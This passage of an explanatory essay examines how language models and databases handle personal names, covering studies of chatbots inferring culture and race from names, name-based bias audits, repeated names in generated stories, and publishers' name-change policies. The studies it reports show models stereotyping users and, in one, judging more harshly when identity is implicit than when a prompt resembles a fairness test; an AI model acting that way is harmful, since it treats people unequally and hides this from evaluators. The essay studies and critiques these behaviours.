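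Shared names may explain the weak effects. For users called Maria, the study's bias value was 11.5% for Mexico, 9.1% for the United States, 9.0% for Italy, 4.7% for Spain and 0.8% for Portugal. A Maria from Lisbon would see far more suggestions tied to Mexico than to Portugal.

Pawar and colleagues also asked the models where each name came from, first allowing a list of countries and then only one. For 92.5% of Canadian names, the models included Canada in the list but chose another country as their single answer. The figure was 55% for Brazil and the United Kingdom and 20% for Italy. The researchers call this flattening, which matters when a system acts on the guess, but it results partly from asking for only one country. Far more people called Mark live in the United States than in Canada, so the United States is the better single guess, for the same reason that a program labels every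 Leslie a woman.

The study equates countries with cultures, a limitation Pawar and colleagues acknowledge. An answer about Indian food counts as fitting an Indian name whether the user comes from Punjab or Kerala, and whether she or only her grandparents grew up in India. The study can show that a name shifts answers towards a country's culture, but not whether the user considers that culture her own.

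### Tailoring and presumption

Some users will welcome answers tailored to their names. If Takashi wants Japanese food for a family gathering, a Japanese suggestion saves him from having to specify the cuisine. The best argument for tailoring is that a model that ignored every name would fall back on defaults that favour a few countries. People from elsewhere would keep getting recipes from those countries.

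A wrong guess about a user's culture is harder to fix than no guess. A user who wants Japanese recipes can ask for them in a few words, but one who gets them because of his name may not realise why, so he doesn't know what to correct. Pawar and colleagues suggest that for people from diaspora or multicultural families, repeated guesses like this could act as a persistent "microaggression". That is plausible, but they did not survey any users.

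Whether ancestry is relevant depends on the question. If a user asks what to wear to a traditional family wedding, the answer needs to fit the family, and the chatbot can ask which traditions they follow. A question about what to wear to a job interview gives no reason to consider ancestry. For everyday questions, offering suggestions from several cultures avoids both presuming a user's culture from their name and defaulting to American culture.

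The W3C's advice to ask for names according to how they will be used is useful here too. People who tell a chatbot what to call them are giving a name for that purpose, not as evidence of what they eat. If a developer wants to infer diet from the name, users should at least be able to see that this is happening and turn it off.

### Ranking students by name

Schools and employers also use language models to assess people, where assumptions based on a name can do more harm than a poorly chosen recipe. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict students' results and prospects from only a full name. They combined first names and surnames from five groups into 25,000 full names, then added 20,000 that paired a first name typical of white Americans with another group's surname.

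| Names | School maths score, boys | Difference for girls | Suggested hourly pay, boys | Difference for girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | +0.9 | $20.40 | −$0.30 |
| Indian | 85.6 | +1.4 | $20.10 | −$0.50 |
| White | 84.7 | +2.0 | $20.10 | −$0.20 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | +1.9 | $18.50 | −$0.30 |
| Thai | 79.2 | +0.6 | $17.90 | −$0.10 |

The model predicted higher marks for girls than for boys in every group but suggested paying them less for work as a research assistant, although the pay difference for Thai names was too small to distinguish from zero. On a scale of 0 to 10, the model rated the chance of becoming a chief executive at 7.7 for boys with Chinese names and 5.6 for boys with Thai names.

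Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo had expected white names to rank first. Their results show why a single "Asian" category can mislead, since it would have averaged the highest- and lowest-ranked groups. But their analysis uses Chinese names to represent all of East Asia and Thai names to represent all of Southeast Asia, which repeats the problem on a smaller scale.

Western first names had mixed effects on predicted school maths scores. In one comparison, they raised the score from 82.5 to 84.3 for girls with Thai surnames but lowered it from 86.1 to 84.0 for boys with Chinese surnames.

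These numbers show what the model associates with names, but they are weaker evidence of how it would mark an essay. The researchers left out all other information to isolate the effect of the name, so the model could only use the name or give everyone the same number. A teacher who uploads a student's work gives the model much better evidence, and the gap might then shrink or vanish.

Their follow-up study, *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026), covers nine ethnic groups and adds a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3. The prompts were in English, Chinese or Thai, and the names appeared in Latin letters or in the script of the prompt. Each model predicted a maths competition score and rated how "authentic" the person was. The 45,000 names and 20 combinations of model, language, script and task produced 900,000 responses.

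DeepSeek's maths ranking hardly changed between conditions. Chinese names always came first and Russian names second, while white, Hispanic and Black names came last. GPT-4o-mini's ranking depended on the script. In Thai prompts, it ranked the same Chinese names first in Latin letters but sixth in Thai script. Its maths rankings in the three Latin-script conditions had an average correlation of 0.94 with one another, where 1 means an identical order, and 0.66 with its rankings in the other two conditions. Authenticity ratings changed more, with GPT-4o-mini putting Thai names last in English and first in Thai script.

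This pattern may have arisen because transliteration made some names harder to recognise, since a Chinese name in Thai letters records only its sound. A stable stereotype of Chinese students would not explain it, because respelling a name does not change who the student is. The choice of names could also have affected the maths results. Some names came from the rosters of international academic and music competitions, so the models may have learned them partly from pages about contest winners. Neither study tested an OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024.

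### When users say who they are

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 simulated conversations to test whether users can prevent wrong guesses by stating their identity. The misleading cues were stereotyped interests, not names. In one example, a user introduces himself as a man and then talks about clothing design. The models were small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

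The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a user's stated group from the models' internal states. The models mostly retained the stated identity in conversations about neutral topics, but stereotyped topics could override it. In Gemma, this happened with non-binary users, white users, and users whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. For them, the probe detected the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. In Llama, the probe detected the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

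Asking a chatbot what it has inferred would not reveal most of these assumptions. When asked direct questions such as "What is my race?", the models seldom named the stereotyped group. But when users made indirect requests, such as for advice or a story, Gemma's mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by pushing a model's internal states towards the identity the user had stated, though pushing too hard produced garbled text. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which most users don't have. It also didn't prevent stereotyped answers when users had said nothing about themselves.

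### What a name test measures

Researchers who use names to study bias usually assume that any other sign of the same group would give a similar result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. It used questions about health, salaries and legal rights whose correct answers do not depend on race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss.

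They signalled the user's race in four ways:

- a first name in the chatbot's memory;
- a version of the question in African American English, which they compared with the original wording;
- an earlier conversation by someone from the group;
- a plain statement, such as that the user is a Black man.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved a model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then calculated whether two cues moved the same answers in the same direction.

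| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Black names and white names | 0.99 |
| Statements that the user is Black and that the user is white | 0.89 |
| Names and statements, same race | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, Black users | 0.49 |

Overall, how a prompt conveyed race made more difference than which race it conveyed. The same kind of cue for different races produced a correlation of about 0.98, compared with about 0.66 for different cues for the same race.

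The format of the cues probably explains part of this. Black and white names both appear in a one-line note, and the note may change the answer whatever name it contains. Statements of race use the same kind of note, and they were the cue most similar to names. A past conversation adds much more text on a different subject.

A correlation can also miss a constant gap. If a model advised every user with a Black name to ask for $1,000 less than a user with a white name, the two sets of answers would still correlate perfectly. Tonneau and colleagues therefore compared average answers too. For names, they found little or no difference between the averages for Black and white users.

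Other cues often led to different conclusions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly conflicting results on whether Black or white users got more favourable answers. The researchers used the direction found with most cues as a reference. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted this reference in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Audits using only names would seldom have done so, but that doesn't show that their results are correct.

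Names may have had little effect because the models seldom inferred race from them. When the researchers asked for the user's race and allowed "unknown" as an answer, GPT-5.2 identified 9% to 36% of users with Black names as Black, depending on the list of names, and Llama identified 5% to 11%. Both were correct more than 99% of the time when the prompt stated that the user was Black. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by about $1,239 between the races it inferred, but by only $238 between the races the researchers meant to signal. The smaller difference was not distinguishable from zero.

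A test that finds no difference between names is weak evidence that a model treats Black and white people alike. Differences are also hard to interpret, because names suggest social class as well as race and models handle some names better than others for technical reasons. Finding a difference supports a claim about how a model treats users with names like Tyrone, but extending that claim to Black users in general requires evidence from other cues to race.

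*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compares different cues to a person's group, using more than 10 million responses from seven models, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Average answers for a group were strongly correlated across cues, but the choice of cue could change which groups appeared to get different answers. Highly explicit cues produced stronger bias than implicit ones.

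Real conversations suggest that models' answers often depend more on the topic than on inferences about the user's demographics. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and the newer Qwen 3.6 conversations by people who had reported their own demographics, followed by questions like Tonneau and colleagues'. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but by at most $571 between the most distinct groups. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. When a more powerful model, Kimi K2.6, tried to infer those demographics, it did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency.

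Unstated identity may still matter in newer models. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1, moral dilemmas about another person. Some prompts stated the person's race and gender, while others contained a logic puzzle from which the model had to work them out. With the puzzle, the rate of switches to the option worse for the person rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rate of switches in the person's favour barely changed.

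Shafiei and colleagues infer that models behave more fairly when an explicit label makes a prompt resemble a fairness test. They argue that if the result were only a side effect of the puzzle, it would have appeared with both kinds of switch. But outcomes worsened on average for every racial group, including white people, although three models, including GPT-4o, became more favourable to the person. The experiment is therefore better evidence of harsher decisions than of unequal ones.

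### Whether name tests essentialise

To get a clear signal, researchers choose names strongly associated with a group. Tonneau and colleagues took from each of three lists the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender, and Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo excluded ambiguous names. These tests therefore represent Black users by people with unusually distinctive names and leave out the many Black Americans whose names are equally common among white Americans.

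Using a name like Tyrone to test an association isn't essentialist in itself, because a researcher can do so without believing that Black men share an inner nature, or even a typical name. But presenting the result as a fact about Black users in general treats members of the group as alike, which is one of the two components of essentialist belief that Haslam and colleagues identified. Treating them as alike doesn't imply the other component, that membership is natural and fixed.

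More careful labels can prevent some of this. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, for example, calls the names it uses for non-binary people "unisex". Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users produce, checking what else each cue conveys, and reporting the results separately.

The findings also count against an essentialist account of the models, in which a model has one fixed representation of Black people and applies it whenever it detects a Black user. If that account were right, different cues that a model recognised should have had similar effects. Dialect changed OLMo's answers more than the other models' answers, even though OLMo never inferred from dialect that the user was Black.

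Names are still worth testing because chatbots receive them in real use. A CV-screening company needs to know whether its software ranks an applicant named Tyrone below an equally qualified applicant with another name. That would be unfair to Tyrone whether the cause was race, class or how the model splits his name into tokens.

### Names that models invent

Language models also generate names for fictional characters. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 texts, including very short stories, from five models in late 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts described Americans in everyday situations and didn't mention race. Half of them described an unequal relationship, such as a doctor caring for a patient.

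The researchers estimated the characters' race from their first names, mainly using Florida's voter register. They split each character between groups, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with scientific authors. The main objection to labelling real people doesn't apply to invented characters, who have no self-identification to contradict. But a voter register is only a rough guide to how readers perceive a name, which is what matters here.

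Shieh and colleagues report that the models, which are now long out of date, often omitted characters from minority groups or gave them subordinate roles. They estimate that members of these groups were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to encounter a subordinate portrayal of their group than a representative or empowering one. Ratios can be this large when the favourable portrayals almost never occur.

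Research on more recent models has focused on how often they repeat the same names. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) analysed 20,000 generated stories and found the name Elias in 26.5% of them, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked 100 times to name a software developer and chose Marcus Chen every time.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured repetition in 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. Their measure is the probability that two characters picked at random share a name:

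probability = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of characters, and cᵢ is the number with name *i*. If three of ten characters are called Elara and the other seven all have different names, the probability is (3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 6.7%. The average in the baseline stories was 7.3%.

Banning the most common names led the models to repeat other names instead, many of them invented, and the share of names found in lists of real names fell by more than half. A more successful method had the model propose several sets of names, then favoured those that had seldom appeared in earlier stories. This reduced the average probability to 0.4% and kept the share of real names close to its original level.

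Repetition is not necessarily a representational harm. The name Elara doesn't obviously belong to any community, and a model could get a perfect score on the repetition measure by using thousands of English names and no others. The measure also keeps only the first given name and removes accents, so it would treat María José and Maria as the same name.

If a model gives every software developer a Chinese surname, as in "Marcus Chen", its stories repeat a stereotype of Asian Americans as technical workers, even if each character is successful and likeable. Counting repeated names would miss the stereotype, and counting who gets high-status jobs would make the portrayal look favourable. To detect it, researchers have to check which groups' names the model gives to which roles.

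## How naming systems can reinforce existing power

Governments were standardising people's names centuries before software did. Villagers can tell one John from another by his trade, his farm or a nickname, but those clues mean little to an outside tax collector. Scott, Tehranian and Mathias argue in *The Production of Legal Identities Proper to States* (2002) that states promoted permanent surnames to solve this problem. Once children kept their father's surname, an official who had never visited the village could find a man in a register and work out what he owed and who would inherit his land.

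Some governments imposed surnames by decree. In the Philippines in 1849, the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, had officials assign surnames from an alphabetical catalogue, and in some towns most families got surnames starting with the same letter. According to Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the decree also barred priests and officials from accepting a petition or deed under any other name, so families could still use their old names at home but not in documents defending their land.

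In the United States, officials who divided reservations into private plots after 1887 wanted Native American families to share surnames so that land could pass to identifiable heirs. Many communities had no family names, and a person might take several names in a lifetime. Officials and schools replaced or translated these names, and Gautam and colleagues list Canada and Australia among the other countries that forced Western names on Indigenous people. A registered surname could help heirs prove a claim, but officials chose which naming customs to accept.

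Online platforms later made similar rules. Facebook required people to use their "authentic" names and let any user report another user's name as fake. In 2014 one user reported several hundred accounts, many belonging to drag performers, and Facebook suspended performers who used their stage names. The next year it locked out Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota writer, because it doubted her surname. Facebook apologised to the performers and later let users explain why they used a particular name, but it kept the rule. Haimson and Hoffmann analyse the policy in *Constructing and Enforcing "Authentic" Identity Online* (2016), which Gautam and colleagues cite as an example of institutions enforcing their power through names.

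### The argument in premises

Gautam and colleagues argue that language technology continues this pattern. Their discussion suggests an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems that handle names take the conventions of dominant groups as their default.
2. People whose names or identities don't fit these conventions suffer more errors and do more of the work of correcting them.
3. Organisations publish the resulting labels and records, and others reuse them as fact.
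4. Reuse makes the conventions harder to escape.
5. The systems therefore strengthen the hierarchy that made those conventions dominant.

Academic publishers, among others, use forms that require a surname. South Indian scholars without one often have to enter their father's given name, and readers may then credit the work to the wrong name. In *Making a Name for Myself*, Pranav, Gautam and colleagues (2026) interviewed a researcher whose passport splits her Arabic surname in two, so citations include only part of it.

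The best evidence on errors for the second premise is the large survey of scholars, which found much higher rates of misgendering for some groups than for others. Evidence from citations is less clear. Pranav and colleagues compared the bibliographies of 106,410 AI papers with databases that let authors update their own names, then classified 2,738 of the discrepancies by hand. Compound names, such as double surnames and those with "van" or "de", were the largest category (27.5%). The team concludes that the system works against people with non-Anglophone names. But typing errors (24.0%) and nicknames such as "Rob" for "Robert" (23.8%) were almost as common, and they affect English names too. To show that people with compound names fare worse, the study would have to compare their error rate with that of other authors.

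More direct evidence on the work of correction comes from a small survey by Pranav and colleagues, who asked 36 researchers, most of them transgender, about changing their names. Only four had got their old name removed completely. Of the 22 who kept track of citations, 18 still found their old name in recent papers after publishers had updated the records. One interviewee found only five of her publications under her correct name in Scopus, a database that universities consult when hiring, and correcting her record took months. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

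Some researchers avoid this work by changing their names to fit the software. One interviewee with two Spanish surnames dropped her mother's and hyphenated the parts of her father's. Another, with a common East Asian surname, reversed the order of her names because searches by surname and initial would otherwise have mixed her papers with other people's. These changes support the fourth premise because each one gives the database another name that fits its default.

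### Published gender labels

A list of computational linguists sorted by gender illustrates the third premise. In *He Said, She Said*, Vogel and Jurafsky (2012) studied how many researchers in their field were women and what they worked on. The ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, doesn't record gender, so they labelled the gender of 12,692 authors themselves.

They started with first names that belonged to only one gender in all their name lists, and used grammatical endings for languages such as Czech. For ambiguous names, they relied on their own acquaintance with the authors, photographs on web pages, and colleagues in China, Taiwan and Singapore. They labelled everyone called Jan as male, reasoning that American women called Jan usually publish under a longer form of the name. A baby-name website supplied 1,287 more labels. The method they describe did not include asking the authors.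 The final count was 8,573 men, 3,359 women and 761 people whose gender they couldn't determine.

The study had a legitimate purpose, and its trend line showed women's share of authors rising from about 19% in 1980 to 29% in 2007. Reporting that result required only totals, but Vogel and Jurafsky also released the individual labels for other researchers to use. The Stanford NLP Group's *Gender in the ACL Anthology* offers the authors' names for download, sorted by gender, with a request to email corrections. Publishing the list lets others check the study, but it also turns an estimate about a field into thousands of claims about individuals, who have to find and report any mistakes themselves.

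Mohammad (2020), in *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research*, reused 11,932 of these labels to sort authors into men and women and to test two lists of first names, drawn from US birth records and from authors of biomedical papers. Where the lists gave a gender, it matched the labels more than 98% of the time, so Mohammad used them to classify more authors. The labels and the two lists together covered 28,682 of the 37,733 people in the archive.

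The 98% figure is less reassuring than it looks because Vogel and Jurafsky took many of their labels from name lists, including one from the US census, so the test partly compared one name list with another. If both lists recorded a trans woman under her former name as a man, that answer would have counted as correct.

The labels also gained authority when Mohammad reused them. The 2020 paper describes its groups as authors who had "self-reported" their gender or who had names commonly associated with it. But Vogel and Jurafsky don't mention anyone reporting their own gender, though some people may have emailed corrections afterwards. This is good evidence that researchers can come to treat a guess about someone's gender as a fact.

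Mohammad defends the paper on the grounds that it reports only totals and doesn't aim to infer anyone's gender. The paper acknowledges that surveys would be more inclusive but notes that self-reports are hard to obtain for an archive that goes back to 1965. The totals showed that women were first authors of about 29% of the papers, with no improvement since the mid-2000s, and that those papers received 37.6 citations on average, compared with 50.4 for papers whose first author was a man.

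Gautam and colleagues object that the published labels misgender some scientists and list others under former names. They report that some of those affected have spoken about the harm, but their only source is a personal communication from one researcher. The complaint is credible given how Vogel and Jurafsky made the list, but Gautam and colleagues don't estimate how many labels are wrong. They also report that Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore later used the labels in their work on a gender classifier. Correcting the list on Stanford's page would not change copies that other researchers had already downloaded.

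### Name-change policies

Researchers who change their names face a similar problem with their own publications. Theresa Jean Tanenbaum, who studies how people use computers, changed her name in 2019 after two decades of publishing. Her publishers refused to update her earlier work, according to PinkNews' *A trans academic asked her publishers to change her name* (2020). She had to either abandon that work or keep drawing attention to her old name. LSE's *For academic publishing to be trans inclusive* (2020) reports that mismatched names had forced trans researchers to explain their transition in job and grant applications. Many trans people call their former name a deadname, and call the use of it for them "deadnaming".

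No major publisher had a formal name-change policy before 2017, according to Pranav and colleagues. The first attempt to create one at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large scientific society, collapsed after a senior member harassed the person leading it. ACM rejected a new proposal in 2019, then approved a compromise that required signed letters from co-authors. ACM processed requests one at a time, so an author with many papers could delay everyone behind them for months. It adopted a better policy in 2021, and other publishers followed, including IEEE, a society of engineers, in 2025.

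How well these policies work still depends on the publisher. Interviewees reported waits of about two weeks at the ACL Anthology, six to nine months at ACM and Elsevier, and more than two years at PLOS One, though each figure comes from four people at most. ProQuest, a database company, has no policy and charges a fee for each paper. Researchers can correct their own Google Scholar profile but not their co-authors' profiles. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, has been discussing the matter with advocates for years but has not issued formal guidance.

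Even when a publisher changes an author's name quickly and thoroughly, the former name generally remains in other people's bibliographies, as Social Science Space's *Publishers changing the names of trans people in their own work* (2021) points out. NAACL, a leading conference on language technology, responded in 2021 by offering to search its papers for such citations before publication and ask authors to correct them, though it could not guarantee that they would. Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation, built a tool that checks papers for mistaken citations, according to *Queer In AI* (2023).

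Pranav and colleagues estimate that deadnaming in citations fell from 25.3 cases per 1,000 papers in 2019 to 1.9 in 2024, then rose to 2.5 in 2025. They credit the new policies and the campaign behind them. The rate had dropped to 5.3 by 2021, two years before the ACL Anthology adopted its policy, so campaigning and changed habits probably explain much of the decline. The yearly figures are uncertain because only about 41 of the discrepancies the team classified (1.5%) were deadnames, so the small rise in 2025 could be due to chance.

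Some interviewees suspect that language models caused the rise. One contrasted 15,000 citations under her former name with 100 papers that use the right one. A model trained on all of them would mostly learn the former name, even if every publisher had corrected its records. This example best illustrates the fourth premise, although the study did not measure how many of the new errors language models caused.

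### The weakest step

The first three premises have reasonable support, and the fourth has some. The step from these premises to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because people at the bottom of a hierarchy can carry an unfair burden for decades without the hierarchy becoming stronger. For example, 11 of the 36 survey respondents said that their citation records were fragmented, but nobody has compared their careers with those of similar researchers whose records were intact.

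Events since 2019 also count against the conclusion. According to Pranav and colleagues, a small group of trans scholars with little formal power over publishers got every major publisher to adopt a name-change policy within about two and a half years. The policies also helped other people, such as researchers who change their names when they marry. These gains may not last. Two interviewees feared that publishers would withdraw the policies, and Queer in AI has lost sponsors because of the political climate in the United States.

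The argument also treats power as a single hierarchy, though a dataset can help to challenge one hierarchy while supporting another. Mohammad used the published labels to document men's advantage over women, which may help people who want to reduce it. But the same labels rest on the assumption that everyone is a man or a woman, and that a name shows which.

The claim that naming systems reinforce existing power is most plausible where people can't avoid the system. Clavería's decree strengthened colonial rule because people needed the new surname to own land or go to court. A civil registry or payment system that rejects certain names has some of the same power over people. A bibliography or a chatbot that people can stop using has much less.

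### A classifier that makes no mistakes

The harms discussed so far come from errors, but a system that makes no errors can also reinforce existing power. Suppose a government that persecutes a religious minority acquires a program that always infers religion correctly from names. Nobody would have a wrong label to correct, but the police could use the program to find members of the minority in any list of employees or tenants.

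This program strengthens the government's power over the minority more directly than any misspelled citation could, and it does more harm as it becomes more accurate. A name-based system can therefore reinforce a hierarchy without making errors.

Where a government has no register of people's religion, a program that guesses religion from names supplies information that officials would otherwise have to gather person by person. A state that already has such a register gains little from the program and could find the people it wants to harm without it. Governments have also changed names to make them easier to classify. In 1938 the Nazi government ordered Jews in Germany to add "Israel" or "Sara" to their names unless they already had a given name from an official list of Jewish names.

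Scott discusses a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in 1941, under German occupation, showing where the city's Jews lived. Scott observes that the same information could in principle have helped someone to feed these people instead of deporting them. Accurate recognition gives power to whoever holds the information, but its accuracy doesn't indicate how they will use it.

### A group that software cannot read

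Now suppose the minority's ancestors took the majority's names several generations ago. The program classifies everyone in the minority as a member of the majority, so its error rate for the minority is 100%. By the usual measures this is complete erasure, but it also keeps the police from finding them. A well-meaning developer who fixed the error by collecting better data would put them in danger.

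Trans researchers seek a limited version of this protection. They want databases to credit them with all their work without revealing to readers that they have transitioned. The campaigners' principles for name changes include "invisibility", meaning that a publisher shouldn't issue a correction notice that shows the old and new names side by side. One interviewee complained that a publisher's incomplete update had exposed her as transgender next to the name of her workplace.

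If names don't reveal who belongs to a minority, audits that rely on names would miss discrimination against it. Members of the group may disagree about whether the added safety is worth that loss, and the answer could change with the next election.

The two cases don't show that better recognition is a mistake, because "recognition" can mean either handling a name properly or working out what group its bearer belongs to. Handling a name properly means accepting it, spelling it correctly and keeping it attached to the right person. This usually serves the bearer, although any accurate record can help a hostile government find someone. Working out a person's group serves whoever wants that information. Equal error rates, a common goal in fairness research, don't show whether a system is used to help a minority or to hunt down its members.

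### Whether systems only mirror society

A common objection is that language technology merely reflects the world. Most people called Maria are women, most American forms follow American customs, and a model trained on unequal text will reproduce inequality. On this view, blaming the software distracts from changing society.

Blodgett and colleagues argue that social hierarchies and language systems are "coproduced", meaning each helps to create the other. Hierarchies influence which systems companies build and for whom, and those systems affect people's lives. They repeat an account of an Apple employee who asked why the company was adapting its voice assistant to Australian, Singaporean and Indian English but not to African American English. The boss answered that Apple's products were for the premium market. Discrimination has made it harder for Black Americans to build wealth, so a company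 that builds only for wealthy customers adds to that disadvantage.

Developers also decide for themselves which associations a system should keep. Devinney discusses a well-known chart of gendered words on which researchers drew a line between associations they wanted to remove and those they considered acceptable. Other people might have drawn the line elsewhere. Gautam and colleagues distinguish showing that a model reproduces people's associations with a name from saying that it should. A translation system designed to preserve the usual gender of a name turns a common association into a rule.

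The objection also fits the list of linguists poorly because a downloaded file, unlike a mirror, doesn't change when the person does. It still lists a scientist under a name and gender she left behind years ago.

These replies show that systems do more than reflect society, but not how much difference the systems make. Blodgett and colleagues draw mainly on research about language and society outside computing, and they offer coproduction as a question for researchers to pursue. Their practical advice is sound whatever the size of the effect. They want researchers to ask questions that error rates alone can't answer: who takes part in decisions about a system, whether it shifts power towards oppressive institutions, and whether it enables predictions that a community doesn't want anyone to make.

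### Who gets to decide

Self-identification lets people decide what their records contain. Some of the people Pranav and colleagues interviewed imagined publishers displaying each author's name from ORCID, a registry in which researchers control their own entries, so that a single change would update every paper. That would fix most of the problems with outdated names.

Even when people identify themselves, the institution decides which options to offer and what to do with the answers. Mohammad points out that researchers often ignore what people write in an open text box, or combine the answers in ways the respondents can't control. An honest answer may also be dangerous for members of a persecuted minority, so self-identification protects people only if they are free not to answer.

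Community participation gives a group some influence over the rules as well as its members' own records. The name-change campaign is an example, but it also shows how little influence participants have when an institution can overrule them. ACM could reject the campaigners' proposal outright, and it controlled the name changes they badly needed. One campaigner recalled that the prospect of a name change had kept other committee members in line.

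Participation also raises the question of who speaks for a group when its members disagree, as Devinney says they do about how they want systems to represent them. Participation is still uncommon in research. Weber and colleagues found that of 15 papers on classifying text, most of them about hate speech, only three involved queer people.

Refusal can come from the people a system classifies or from the people who build it. Weber and colleagues describe users who leave the gender question blank or write ambiguously on purpose because they reject being categorised at all. They add that current technology rarely accommodates this, since a system that requires a label will usually assign one anyway. People who refuse can also lose access to a service, especially when a form can't be submitted without an answer.

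Developers are better placed to refuse. In 2016, thousands of American technology workers signed a public pledge, neveragain.tech, not to help the government build databases that target people by race, religion or national origin. Refusal is the only one of the three remedies that directly addresses the danger of an accurate classifier, though the government may find somebody else to do the work. But if developers refused ever to infer groups from names, they would also end lending audits that rely on such inferences, so a system's purpose and users matter as much as its method.

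Refusal can also be partial. Vogel and Jurafsky could have published their totals and described their method without releasing the names. Other researchers would have found the results harder to check, but nobody would have had to email Stanford to correct their gender on a public list.
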